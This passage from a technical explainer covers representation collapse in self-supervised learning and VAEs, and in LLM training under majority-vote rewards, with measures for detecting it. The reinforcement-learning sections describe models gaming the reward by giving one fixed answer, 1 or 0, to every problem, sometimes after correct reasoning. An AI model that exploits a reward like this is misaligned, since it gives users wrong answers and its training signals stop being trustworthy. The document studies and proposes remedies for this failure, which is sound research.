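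The full analysis allows many dimensions but assumes a linear network, equal variance in every direction of the data and a symmetric predictor. Each direction then follows its own pair of equations, so some directions can collapse while others do not. To test the theory on real networks, Tian and colleagues set the predictor from the correlations between the encoder's outputs instead of training it. This gave 72.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor and 69.9% for a trained linear one. When they changed the formula so that weak directions got a predictor weight of zero, accuracy on STL-10 fell to about 47% and varied widely between runs. They attribute the drop to weak directions getting stuck at zero.

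Chen and He's explanation of SimSiam has less experimental support. They suggested that the method alternates between choosing a stored representation for each image and fitting the network to it, and that the predictor approximates an average over many views. Zhang and colleagues removed the predictor and computed that average explicitly from 10 or 25 views per image. Training collapsed in both cases, so averaging does not replace the predictor.

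### Partial collapse in small networks

These safeguards work better for some networks than for others. In *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, Li, Efros and Pathak (2022) trained SimSiam on ImageNet with its usual settings but smaller encoders. Accuracy was 68.1% with ResNet-50, 30.0% with ResNet-18, and only 16.8% with ResNet-34, even though ResNet-34 is larger than ResNet-18.

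The small networks were capable of much better representations. A ResNet-18 reached 58.9% when the researchers trained it to reproduce the representations of a fully trained ResNet-50. The problem was therefore how SimSiam trained the small networks.

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on between 1% and 100% of ImageNet, always for 500,000 steps, and classified test images by their nearest neighbours among the representations. Accuracy peaked at 5% of the data and fell as more was used. For ResNet-34, the peak was at 10%. The loss on unseen images kept improving as the training set grew, so it did not reveal the drop in accuracy.

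The representations had partly collapsed. This can happen even if every coordinate varies from image to image. If two coordinates are always equal, for example, each can have a normal standard deviation, but the second adds no information. The coordinate-by-coordinate test that Chen and He used therefore misses this. Li and colleagues instead measured the spread of the representations along perpendicular directions by computing the singular values of the whole set. ResNet-18's representations have 512 such directions. In the networks trained on at least 5% of ImageNet, roughly the last 80 singular values were zero, and with more data the last 300 became noticeably smaller.

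To measure the degree of collapse, the researchers reduced the singular values to one number, which is about 0.5 if all directions have equal spread and 1 if only one direction remains. Across 22 trained networks, this number alone explained 21% of the variation in accuracy, the loss alone explained 6%, and the two together explained 95%. A low loss can mean either that the network predicts well or that little is left to predict, and the measure of collapse distinguishes these cases. The researchers fitted their formula to these same networks, all of them ResNet-18 or ResNet-34, so the 95% figure may be lower for other designs.

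*Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics* shows the same gap between loss and quality in a small transformer trained to predict the representation of each image patch from the patches before it. Without stop-gradient, the loss reached its perfect value of −1.000, but the effective rank of the patch representations, a measure of how many dimensions they use, was 4.0 instead of 17.1 on handwritten digits and 2.1 instead of 21.0 on small colour photographs. Accuracy on the digits fell from 87.3% to 60.0%. On the photographs, accuracy stayed at about 32% despite the severe partial collapse, but this was no better than a linear classifier on the raw pixels. These results come from a single random seed.

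Li and colleagues found that changing the order of the training data could prevent much of the collapse. They split ImageNet into 100 chunks and trained intensively on each one before discarding it, instead of passing over the whole dataset 100 times. They also tried a hybrid that used 40 chunks and then returned to ordinary passes over all the data. All three methods used the same number of training steps.

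| Order of the data | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated passes | 30.0% | 16.8% | 68.1% |
| One chunk at a time | 44.5% | 45.0% | 55.9% |
| Hybrid | 48.3% | 50.3% | 67.6% |

The paper's highlighted gain of 18 percentage points is for ResNet-18 trained with the hybrid method. Training on chunks alone gave a gain of 14.5 points, but ResNet-50 lost 12.2 points with it because that network had not collapsed to begin with and forgot earlier chunks. With the hybrid method, the network began to collapse again as soon as it returned to ordinary passes, but it started from a better position and partly recovered. Li and colleagues do not fully know why chunks help.

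BYOL with ResNet-18 did not show this collapse and reached 47.6% with ordinary passes. The slow target therefore seems to protect smaller networks from collapse, although Chen and He had shown that it was unnecessary for ResNet-50. Width also mattered, since a 26-layer network with wide representations reached 61.7% despite having fewer weights than ResNet-34.

### Accuracy that rises and then decays

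Collapse may also begin only after a network has learned its task. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) trained image classifiers in which each label had its own vector, which changed during training. The loss was the squared distance between an image's representation and its label's vector, so it is zero when every image and label has the same vector.

On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, training accuracy rose quickly and then fell, while the loss kept decreasing. The smallest distance between any two label vectors shrank throughout, even though there was no weight decay to pull them together.

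The paper explains the decline with a model that omits the network and lets the vectors move freely. If every image clearly belongs to one label, the vectors for each group of images meet their label vector and stop moving, so the classes stay apart. Yao and colleagues then let a fraction r of the images belong to all labels at once. These stand for images that are mislabelled or ambiguous, or that the network cannot represent well enough to classify.

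Suppose each class has many images. A label vector then quickly settles at the average of the images attached to it. Measured from the centre of all classes, where the ambiguous images end up, the label lies at (1 − r)d if its unambiguous images lie at distance d. Those images move towards their label at rate γ, so

dd/dt = −γ[d − (1 − r)d] = −γrd.

Each image approaches its own label at rate γ, while the classes approach one another at the slower rate γr. With 5% ambiguous images and γ = 1, the distance from an image to its label halves in about 0.7 time units, and the distance between classes halves in about 14. Training therefore looks successful before the collapse becomes visible.

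This calculation explains the shrinking distances better than the falling accuracy. If all distances shrank by the same factor, each image would still be closest to the same label. Accuracy can fall only if some classes merge before others, or if the remaining errors become larger than the distances between classes.

Adding a predictor and stop-gradient stopped the decline on the digits. In a model where the predictor multiplies every vector by a number p, separate classes can remain at rest with stop-gradient if p² = 1 − r. Without stop-gradient they would need

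(1 + p²)² = 4(1 − r)p².

But (1 + p²)² is never less than 4p², because their difference is (1 − p²)². The equation has no solution for any r above zero, so only collapsed states can remain at rest. Yao and colleagues prove the general version for a linear predictor with many dimensions.

Training may not reach a separated resting state even if one exists. The stop-gradient experiment was a single run of 200 epochs, and the researchers say rare collapses remain possible in longer training. Their setting also uses learnable labels instead of two views of an image, although they note that it becomes the two-view case if each image serves as its own label.

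### Changing the objective

Predictors and stop-gradients leave the constant representation as a global minimum of the loss. Other methods, most commonly contrastive learning, change the loss so that it no longer is one. SimCLR, for example, brings the representations of views of the same image together and pushes apart those of different images, called negative pairs. When the network is trained to pick the matching view among B candidates, a constant representation has a loss of ln B, the same as guessing (5.55 for B = 256). A network that recognises matching views has a lower loss, so collapse is visible in the loss. The disadvantage is that SimCLR needs large batches, of about 4,096 images, to work well, as Chen and He report.

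Negative pairs may prevent collapse simply by subtracting what all representations have in common, without needing to push particular images apart. Zhang and colleagues split each representation into a centre, the average over all images in the batch, and a residual specific to the image. They then trained with one randomly chosen negative image per example. Accuracy was 36.2% when the whole negative representation acted on the encoder. Using only its centre was enough to prevent collapse and raised accuracy to 47.4%, while using only its residual reduced accuracy to 1%.

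Contrastive learning can still lose dimensions. Esser, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2023), in *Representation Learning Dynamics of Self-Supervised Models*, studied linear models with simple losses based on the dot products between representations. Ordinary labels give each output coordinate its own target, but in these self-supervised losses all coordinates follow the same equation, so they end up carrying the same information. The fastest-growing pattern in the data comes to dominate, as in the linear networks that Gusev and colleagues analysed, but here it does so in every coordinate, with or without negative pairs.

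Esser and colleagues also proved that limiting the total size of the weights still allows this one-dimensional solution, but requiring the columns of each weight matrix to be perpendicular and of length 1 rules it out. Some contrastive losses avoid the problem because they make the coordinates interact.

Another approach adds a penalty on the distribution of the representations. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* compares two such penalties. VICReg, which Bardes and colleagues introduced in 2021, penalises low variance in each coordinate and covariance between coordinates. The variance term rules out constant coordinates and the covariance term rules out copied ones, which are the two kinds of partial collapse that Li and colleagues described. LeJEPA, a 2025 method by Balestriero and LeCun, pushes the whole distribution towards a Gaussian. This penalises a constant representation because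 it puts all its probability on one point, which is far from a broad Gaussian.

A penalty on a representation's variance can fail to prevent collapse at a weight where a penalty on its standard deviation works. Suppose the representation has standard deviation t and the prediction loss is et², where e measures how much the views differ. With a penalty of g(1 − t), the total loss is lowest at t = g/(2e), or at t = 1 if that is smaller, so any positive weight g moves training away from a constant. With a penalty of g(1 − t²), the total loss is g + (e − g)t², and the constant remains a minimum unless g is greater than e.

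In *The Sense Paradigm*, encoders with VICReg or with LeJEPA's penalty used nearly all of their dimensions, with an effective rank of 25–32 out of 32. But a representation that uses every dimension may not be useful for a given task. The encoders were parts of world models, which predict how a scene changes after an action. One test measured whether distances between representations revealed irreversible events, such as a cup tipping over. A model with LeJEPA's penalty scored between 0.39 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

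### When a constant is not even a local minimum

The method that *The Sense Paradigm* proposes is called Sense, and it changes the loss so that training can leave a constant in a downhill direction straight away. It measures the distance from representation x to representation y as

d(x→y) = Σ ReLU(yᵢ − xᵢ),

which counts only the coordinates that increase. For each state of the scene, the encoder must identify a later state from the same sequence among B candidates. A candidate's probability is proportional to e^(−d). A constant encoder makes every distance zero, so its loss is again ln B.

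Now add t times the output of some other encoder to the constant. The constant cancels in yᵢ − xᵢ, so every distance is t times what it would be for the other encoder. Let m be the margin, the amount by which the correct candidate is closer than the average candidate under that encoder. For small t, expanding the logarithm gives

loss = ln B − tm + terms of order t².

If any encoder has a positive margin, a small step from a constant encoder towards it lowers the loss, so no constant encoder is a local minimum. For example, if the correct candidate is at distance 1 and the only other candidate is at distance 3, the average distance is 2 and the margin is 1. Scaling both distances by t = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.598, compared with ln 2 = 0.693 for the constant encoder.

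Under a squared prediction loss, the same small change would raise the loss from zero by an amount proportional to t², so the constant is a minimum. For an ordinary contrastive loss based on dot products, the first-order terms cancel when averaged over the batch, so a constant is a stationary point. But if matching pairs are more alike than other pairs, the loss falls at second order, and the constant is a saddle point, like the zero solution of the three-weight network.

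The proposition covers only the loss, not the optimiser. Software usually sets the derivative of a ReLU at zero to zero, so an exactly constant encoder receives no gradient from Sense, even though there are better encoders arbitrarily close to it. Random initialisation avoids this starting point, and none of the paper's runs collapsed. But if the network blocks the gradient, for instance at a dead layer, a better loss cannot restore it.

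### Variational autoencoders that ignore the code

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the constant solution trades one term of the objective against another. The encoder turns an input x into a probability distribution over codes z, and the decoder reconstructs x from a code sampled from that distribution. Training maximises reconstruction quality minus a penalty for how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed prior, usually a standard Gaussian. The penalty is zero if the encoder returns the prior for every input, which is called posterior collapse. It is a form of representation collapse because the distribution over codes no longer depends on the input.

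The decoder's output can still vary after such a collapse. For example, a text decoder that predicts each word from the previous ones can write varied sentences without using the code. But a decoder that sees only the code has no other source of information about the input.

*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) analyses linear VAEs. The ELBO (evidence lower bound), the objective just described, equals the log-likelihood of the data under the decoder minus a gap, which is zero if the encoder returns the correct distribution over codes for each input. In a linear VAE, the encoder can do this, so the best decoder is the one that maximises the likelihood. This makes the model equivalent to probabilistic principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation in data.

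The threshold for losing a direction follows from a short calculation. Take one direction in which the centred data have variance λ. The decoder models it as az plus noise of fixed variance σ², where z has variance 1, so the variance it assigns to the data is m = a² + σ². Apart from a constant, the average log-likelihood is

−½(ln m + λ/m).

Its derivative with respect to m is (λ − m)/(2m²), which is positive below m = λ and negative above it. The best value would be m = λ, but m cannot be smaller than σ². Therefore

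a² = λ − σ² if λ > σ², and a² = 0 otherwise.

The code does not represent a direction in the data when the variance along that direction is at or below the decoder's noise variance, because the noise alone then accounts for all the variation.

The table applies this to data with variances of 4, 1 and 0.25 and a noise variance of 0.5. For each direction that survives, the code carries ½ln(λ/σ²) nats of information about the data.

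| Data variance | Best a² | Information in the code (nats) | Growth rate near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.04 | 5.06 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.12 |

The model keeps two of the three directions. If the noise variance were 4 or more, it would keep none, and the decoder would return the data mean for every code. This constant-output collapse to the optimal constant solution would be the best result available with that much noise.

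Learning the noise variance as well removes this trap. With all three directions lost, the best noise variance is the average of their variances, 1.75. This is less than the strongest direction's variance of 4, so that direction can grow again. Lucas and colleagues proved that the ELBO of a linear VAE has no local maxima beyond those of the likelihood. They also found that the linear analysis predicted the behaviour of deep VAEs with Gaussian noise, which its theorems do not cover.

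### The lagging encoder

*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He et al., 2019) gives a different explanation, based on tracking the encoder and decoder during training. Early on, the encoder's distribution over codes does not match the correct one, which keeps changing as the decoder learns. The codes therefore carry little information useful to the decoder, which learns to ignore them. After that, making the codes informative does not improve the training objective.

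The linear model reproduces the beginning of this process. Let the encoder's average code be bx. When a and b are both close to zero and the encoder's variance is 1, gradient flow on the ELBO gives

da/dt = (λb − a)/σ² and db/dt = λ(a/σ² − b).

While the encoder is uninformative (b = 0), the decoder's weight a shrinks at rate 1/σ². If the noise variance σ² is 0.5, a halves every 0.35 time units. The code is only random noise during this period, so using it less improves the reconstruction.

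In the linear model, the setback is temporary if the direction is above the threshold. The two equations together have a growing solution exactly when λ > σ², and the last column of the table lists the growth rates. For a variance of 1, the rate is 0.56, so a and b eventually grow together. A lasting collapse above the threshold must therefore be caused by something outside the linear model.

A powerful decoder is one possible cause of collapse. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) summarises what He and colleagues observed with decoders that predict each word from the previous ones. The encoder returned the prior for every input long before the decoder stopped depending on the code. This order supports the lagging-encoder account, since the decoder could still have used informative codes when the encoder stopped supplying them.

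The remedy that He and colleagues proposed also supports their account. Before each decoder update, they updated the encoder many times, using measurements of the information in the code to decide when to stop. This avoided collapse without changing the model or the objective. If the decoder's noise had made the code worthless, a better encoder would not have helped, because the threshold calculation already assumes a perfect encoder. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network* argues that the extra updates take too much time and proposes a change to the encoder that adds almost no time.

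The two accounts therefore describe different failures, which need different repairs. A direction below the noise threshold can be recovered only by reducing the noise or changing the objective, while training the encoder further may be enough to recover one above it. A collapsed encoder returns the prior in both cases, so its final output does not identify the cause. A better test would be to take a checkpoint from before the decoder stopped using the code and train only the encoder for a while. The code should become useful again only if the encoder had been lagging.

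## Rewards that one fixed answer maximises

A language model can also supply its own training labels. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each problem, a rule gives each response a reward, and the optimiser makes highly rewarded responses more likely. For mathematics, the rule usually compares the final answer with a known solution. A majority-vote reward replaces the known solution with the answer that most of the model's samples give, but a model that gives the same answer to every problem then gets the highest possible reward.

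### One update

At each step of the training run that Shafayat and colleagues designed, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 16 problems. Software extracted the final answers and found the most common one for each problem. Responses with that answer got a reward of 1 and the others got 0. The optimiser then moved the weights along

Σ A(y) ∇ log π(y|x),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to response y on problem x. The advantage A(y) is the response's reward minus the average reward for that problem.

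Suppose 20 of the 32 responses agree. The average reward is 20/32 = 0.625, so each majority response has an advantage of 0.375 and each of the other 12 has −0.625. The update makes the majority answer more common even if it is wrong, and makes the correct answer rarer if it was among the other 12. If all 32 responses agree, the average reward is 1, every advantage is zero, and the reward no longer changes the model.

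The actual runs instead compared each response with the average of the other 31, which gives 0.387 and −0.645, the same ratio as before. The reward also included a small penalty for drifting from the base model (the model before this training), which can still pull the model weakly back towards it after the votes become unanimous.

### Accuracy rises, then falls

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on three mathematics competitions that were not in the training data. After training on two of the sets, the model was about as accurate as one trained with known solutions. The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. When the model trained on this set, its accuracy at first rose about as fast as with known solutions, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, and then fell sharply. The peak was about 75% of the final accuracy of the model trained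 with known solutions, which kept improving gradually.

As accuracy fell, the reward suddenly rose because the model's samples agreed with one another. The average difference between its token predictions and those of the base model jumped at the same time. The collapse also occurred after more than two passes through one of the easier sets, and a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, collapsed on DAPO too.

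The DAPO run of Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended with the model answering 1 to every problem. When asked how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, the collapsed model wrote "espionage", a dash and the answer 1, though the correct answer is 8. The reward depends only on the final answer, so only the small penalty for drifting from the base model discourages incoherent text.

### Correct reasoning followed by zero

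The text does not have to fall apart when the answer does. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward. They print two responses from step 846. One correctly works out that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, and the other correctly derives the maximum speed of a wheel. Both then give 0 as the final answer and receive the full reward, because every other sample also answered 0. (Elsewhere the paper gives 496 updates as the length of each run, so this one must have run longer.)

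In these two responses, the model still used the problem to compute the solution. Its failure resembles that of a classifier whose representations vary with the input but whose last weight matrix is zero. A reader could recover the correct results from the text, but not from the output of Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit a reward based on majority vote by answering 0 to every mathematics problem.

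Rahman and colleagues found that, with 1,024 training problems, only models specialised in mathematics improved under a majority-vote reward. Qwen2.5-3B improved temporarily on science but collapsed after about 500 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its training reward rose. Rewarding a model for confidence in its own text led to collapse in every setting.

### Why one answer spreads across problems

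Shafayat and colleagues explain the collapse by the fact that an identical response to every problem is optimal under this reward. That fact alone doesn't explain why training settles on one answer for all problems. The reward compares responses only within one problem, so any policy that always gives the same answer to the same problem is optimal, including one that answers every problem correctly. With 30 problems and 1,000 possible answers, there are 10⁹⁰ ways to assign one answer to each problem, and only 1,000 of them use the same answer throughout.

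A model rewarded when its sampled answers agree can also learn to give each problem its own consistent answer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on 30 competition problems and tested it on the same 30, its samples came to agree on nearly every problem, and its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that with so few problems, the votes quickly become unanimous and the reward stops changing the model. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the samples disagree, and giving the same answer to every problem is a simple way to make the samples agree.

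Because a network uses the same weights for every problem, training it on one problem can lead it to give the same answer to another. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) measured this influence between problems in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A small step along a problem's own gradient changed the model's output on that problem less than twice as much as a step along another problem's gradient did. In a batch of 64 or more, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

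A simple calculation shows how one answer could benefit. Suppose a single adjustable score makes the answer 1 more or less likely on every problem. If the model gives this answer with probability p, the average update to the score is

p(r₁ − r̄),

where r₁ is the reward for answering 1 and r̄ is the average reward on that problem. Consider a hard problem on which the model answers 1 in 20% of samples, gives the correct answer in 5%, and gives no other answer in more than 10%. On an easy problem, it gives the correct answer in 90% of samples and answers 1 in 2%. Assume that there are enough samples for the most probable answer to win every vote.

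| Problem | Update to the score for 1, majority vote | Update with known solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | +0.16 | −0.01 |
| Easy | −0.018 | −0.018 |

When rewards are based on known solutions, both the hard and the easy problem make the wrong answer less likely. When they are based on a majority vote, one hard problem outweighs almost nine easy ones. An answer that wins votes on many problems gains support from all of them, while a wrong answer specific to one problem gains support only from that problem.

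Easy problems push this score down more strongly as the shared answer becomes more common. If only this score changes and the two kinds of problem are equally frequent, training settles with the model answering 1 in about 79% of samples on hard problems and 24% on easy ones. With four hard problems for every easy one, 1 eventually becomes more common than the correct answer on the easy problems too. The easy problems then also push the score up, and the model ends up answering 1 to every problem.

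This calculation leaves out everything the model learns about individual problems, so it does not predict when a real run will collapse. But it is consistent with Shafayat and colleagues' observation that harder data led to earlier collapse. It may also help explain why a smaller mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, remained stable in Rahman and colleagues' experiments. They kept only problems that the model solved in at least one of 16 attempts, which removed the hardest ones. One could test this explanation by rewriting the problems so that no two had the same answer and checking whether collapse came later.

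### Why wrong votes often cancel

Majority votes can reinforce wrong answers, yet training on them still produces early gains. Wilson and colleagues argue that this is because errors on separate problems usually push the shared weights in unrelated directions and therefore cancel out. Whether the errors share a direction matters more than how many there are.

The argument rests on how vectors add. If B vectors have length 1 and the average cosine between pairs is ρ, their sum has length

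√(B(1 + (B − 1)ρ)).

Suppose a batch has 256 problems, and the gradients computed from their known solutions each have length 1 and a pairwise cosine similarity of ρ = 0.02. The sum of these gradients has a length of about 40. Suppose also that the majority vote is wrong on half the problems, and that each wrong vote adds an error of length 1 at right angles to the correct update. If the 128 errors are unrelated, their sum has a length of only 11 and turns the update by 16 degrees. A batch ten times as large would reduce this to less than 6 degrees. If the errors are as closely aligned with each other as the correct gradients are, they turn the update by about 28 degrees, and no increase in batch size would bring this below 27 degrees.

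Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. At the start of training, the expected majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the expected update with known solutions, within measurement error. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority-vote reward's errors were about as unrelated as those of a random reward. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the two updates on the same batch were 14 degrees apart.

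The researchers also deliberately corrupted the rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Randomly flipping 20% of them left the expected update direction unchanged, with an estimated cosine of 1.01 with the correct update (sampling error can push the estimate above 1). Flipping 20% by a rule based on response length lowered the cosine to 0.29. Flipping 31% this way lowered it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

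Correct answers can therefore also spread between problems. Wilson and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 134 difficult problems outside the training data, and its majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority was right on 13 of those 66 (20%). Drawing new samples from the same model would have changed about 7%.

The theory is compatible with collapse, because a constant answer is an extreme case of errors with a common direction. It does not predict whether errors that start out unrelated will stay unrelated. Wilson and colleagues trained on only about 6,700 problems (26 steps of 256). On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 6,400 to 9,600 problems, so their run may have ended before a comparable collapse could begin. The models, datasets and number of updates differ, though.

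Majority-vote training already differed in some ways from training with known solutions. The gap between the majority-vote reward and true accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15 in the majority-vote run, but stayed at 0.09–0.10 in the run with known solutions. Errors from successive steps were also slightly aligned and accumulated slightly faster than random errors would. After step 15, the model's outputs became much more random, and Wilson and colleagues did not analyse this stage. On a set of 500 problems, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% by step 20 with majority voting, and to 84.5% with known solutions.

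### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls and keep the best checkpoint. Shafayat and colleagues chose when to stop by using known solutions to a held-out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its peak at that step. Early stopping therefore worked with few labels, but it only preserves what the model has learned. On DAPO, the model still reached only about 75% of the accuracy it could have reached with known solutions.

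### Frozen votes and easier problems

Another option is to collect the majority votes from the base model before training and never update them. A constant answer then earns a reward only on problems where the base model already favoured it, so it no longer maximises the reward. Shafayat and colleagues found that this made training much more stable, with peak accuracy similar to that achieved with updated votes.

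Wilson and colleagues found a drawback to using votes from the frozen base model. At step 20, the frozen model's majority vote was right on 33% of problems, close to the 35% for current votes, but frozen votes delivered only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for current votes. The two results are compatible if frozen votes slow learning but also keep the votes from drifting towards a shared answer. However, Wilson and colleagues measured only single updates, not the long training in which that protection would matter.

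Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, choosing problems either by the base model's accuracy or by how strongly its sampled answers agreed, which needs no labels. Neither version collapsed in three passes through the data, and accuracy was similar to that of training on all of DAPO with known solutions. The majority-vote reward soon levelled off at about 0.9, leaving little disagreement to drive further changes. Shafayat and colleagues say longer training could still lead to collapse.

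### Penalising weak majorities

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives some credit to every answer the model produces, with more weight for common ones. If even the most common answer has too few votes, the method penalises all the responses to that problem. It also gives less weight to problems on which the base model's samples disagreed, and these weights stay fixed during training.

They compared the remedies on 14,000 DAPO problems. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics and science tests.

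| Training method | Qwen3-4B-Base | OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 19.2% |
| Current majority votes | 42.2% | 30.6% |
| Easy problems only | 42.8% | no result given |
| Frozen majority votes | 43.1% | 32.8% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% | 35.8% |
| Known solutions | 51.4% | 39.6% |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, RESTRAIN achieved 97% of the gain from training with known solutions. On the four mathematics tests alone, it achieved about 80%. The overall figure is higher because RESTRAIN did better than training with known solutions on the two science tests. Frozen votes and easy problems gave much smaller gains here than Shafayat and colleagues' results suggest, so the benefit of these two methods seems to depend on the model.

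These accuracies do not show how long RESTRAIN can train without collapsing. In the calculation above, the hard problem reinforced the shared answer because 20% of the samples were enough to win the vote. RESTRAIN can penalise such a weak majority, which should make a collapse less likely to start. But it penalises only low agreement, so it would not penalise a model that already gives the same answer to everything, because that model's votes are unanimous.

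The same weakness affects the reward that Zhang and colleagues propose in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. This reward scores a response by whether each step makes the response's final answer more likely than the alternatives from other samples. Correct responses tended to settle on their answer earlier and more steadily than incorrect ones. On one mathematics test, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 51.2% with this method and 51.8% with known solutions. But a model that is certain from the start that it will answer 0 also favours its own answer at every step, so by the paper's definitions it would get the maximum consistency score. A separate bonus rewards unexpected text but does not check whether the final answer fits the problem.

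### Checking against outside information

Rewarding a model for matching known solutions removes the incentive to give one fixed answer, since that answer earns a reward only on the problems it happens to solve. The solutions need not all be correct. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of them with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, and replacing 30% had little effect in most settings. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, but performance deteriorated when 50% or more were replaced for Llama models in those subjects and for Qwen models on graph problems.

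A learned reward model, a separate network trained to score responses, also brings in outside information, but its mistakes can push training in a consistent direction. Wilson and colleagues tested a reward model whose expected update had a cosine of 0.982 with the correct update, slightly but measurably short of 1. They attribute the gap to biases that the reward model applies to every problem, such as scoring confident responses higher. They measured this only at the start of training, and a small error that always points the same way can accumulate over a long run.

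Training the model better beforehand may help when no outside check is available. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on worked solutions that included the reasoning. The resulting model improved when rewarded by majority vote, but the standard instruction-tuned version did not. A model trained on the same mathematical text, but with solutions that left out the reasoning, did not show this improvement.

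## What to record during training and how often

A dead layer, strong weight decay and a majority-vote reward can each make a network give the same output for every input. The finished networks may behave alike, so finding the cause usually requires measurements logged during training. Engineers have to choose what to measure and how often before they know whether anything will go wrong.

### Measures of collapse

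Most of these measurements use a probe set, a fixed group of inputs fed to the network at intervals during training. Because the inputs stay the same, any change in the results comes from the network.

In the table, L is the loss on the probe set and L* is the loss of the best constant output. The share of probe inputs that the network assigns to class c is p_c, and the share of prompts to which a language model gives the final answer a is q_a. The representations have singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and rᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values.

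| Measure | Formula | Sign of collapse | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement over the constant baseline | 1 − L/L* | zero or less | an output no better than a constant, whatever the cause |
| Output variance ratio | ρ, as defined earlier | near 0 | a constant output, including a badly chosen one |
| Diversity of predicted classes | 1 ÷ (C Σ p_c²) | 1/C | one label for every input, even if the scores still vary |
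| Dead-unit fraction | units at zero on every probe input ÷ units in the layer | 1 in any layer | a dead layer |
| Gradient norm by layer | length of the gradient for that layer's weights | near 0 in some layers | a blocked gradient |
| Agreement across prompts | Σ q_a² | near 1 | one fixed answer, as under a majority-vote reward |
| Stable rank | Σ σᵢ² ÷ σ₁² | near 1 | one dominant direction, as when all tokens look alike |
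| Effective rank | exp(−Σ rᵢ ln rᵢ) | far below its healthy value | partial collapse, as under self-supervised objectives |

The 90/10 classifier that has learned only the class frequencies has an accuracy of 90% but no improvement over the baseline. The digit classifier that always gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.91 has an improvement of −0.80. A network whose answers vary but are confidently wrong also scores below zero, so the variance ratio is needed to distinguish it from a collapsed network.

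Plotting ρ on a logarithmic scale helps distinguish a collapse from the constant phase of a healthy run. In the earlier example with two images and an input bias, ρ rises from 0.0000003 at time 4 to 0.0008 at time 8. Both values look like zero on a linear scale, but on a logarithmic scale they lie on a steeply rising line. In a lasting collapse, the line is flat or falling.

The measured dead-unit fraction depends on the size of the probe set. A unit that is active for 1% of inputs outputs zero on all of 100 random probe inputs with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With 512 inputs, the probability is 0.6%. A unit can also be active without helping to tell the classes apart, so Gusev and colleagues measured the effective fraction of hidden units that contribute to class-dependent scores. In their network this fraction fell sharply near the bottom of the accuracy dip and rose again during the recovery.

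The gradient norm of the whole network can look normal while some weights receive no gradient, as happened to the query and key weights in the collapsed transformers. Logging the norm for each layer and each kind of weight shows where the gradient stops. A small average gradient can mean either that the gradients of individual examples cancel out, as they do at an ordinary minimum, or that they are all zero, as they are below a dead layer. Averaging the norms of the per-example gradients distinguishes these cases. The per-example gradients can also all be zero when weight decay or gradient noise has pulled the weights to zero, which can be identified by logging the norm of the weights.

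For a language model, agreement across prompts must be distinguished from agreement among samples for the same prompt, which is what a majority-vote reward measures. Suppose 30 probe problems have 30 different correct answers. A model that reliably solves them all and a model that always answers "1" both have perfect agreement among samples for each problem, but agreement across prompts is 1/30, or about 0.03, for the first model and 1 for the second. If some problems share a correct answer, agreement across prompts should be compared with the value of Σ q_a² for the correct answers.

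### Two measures of rank

Stable rank and effective rank can differ widely for the same representations. Suppose the singular values are 10, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 103, so the stable rank is 103/100 = 1.03. For the effective rank, the shares rᵢ are 10/13 and three times 1/13. The entropy is

(10/13) ln(13/10) + (3/13) ln 13 = 0.794,

and e^0.794 is about 2.2.

If the last two singular values fall to zero, the representations lose two of their four dimensions. The stable rank hardly changes, from 1.03 to 1.01, but the effective rank drops from 2.2 to 1.4. Effective rank is therefore better for detecting the loss of weak directions. Stable rank mainly measures how strongly one direction dominates.

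The formula must also stay the same throughout a run. Some researchers compute effective rank from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squared singular values if the representations are centred. Singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 2.2, but using their squares gives 1.18.

Subtracting the average representation first can change the result even more. If every input gives the same vector plus a little random noise, the uncentred representations have a rank close to 1. After centring, only the noise is left, which may spread evenly over every dimension and make the rank look healthy even though the representation has collapsed. Recording the total variance alongside the rank prevents this mistake.

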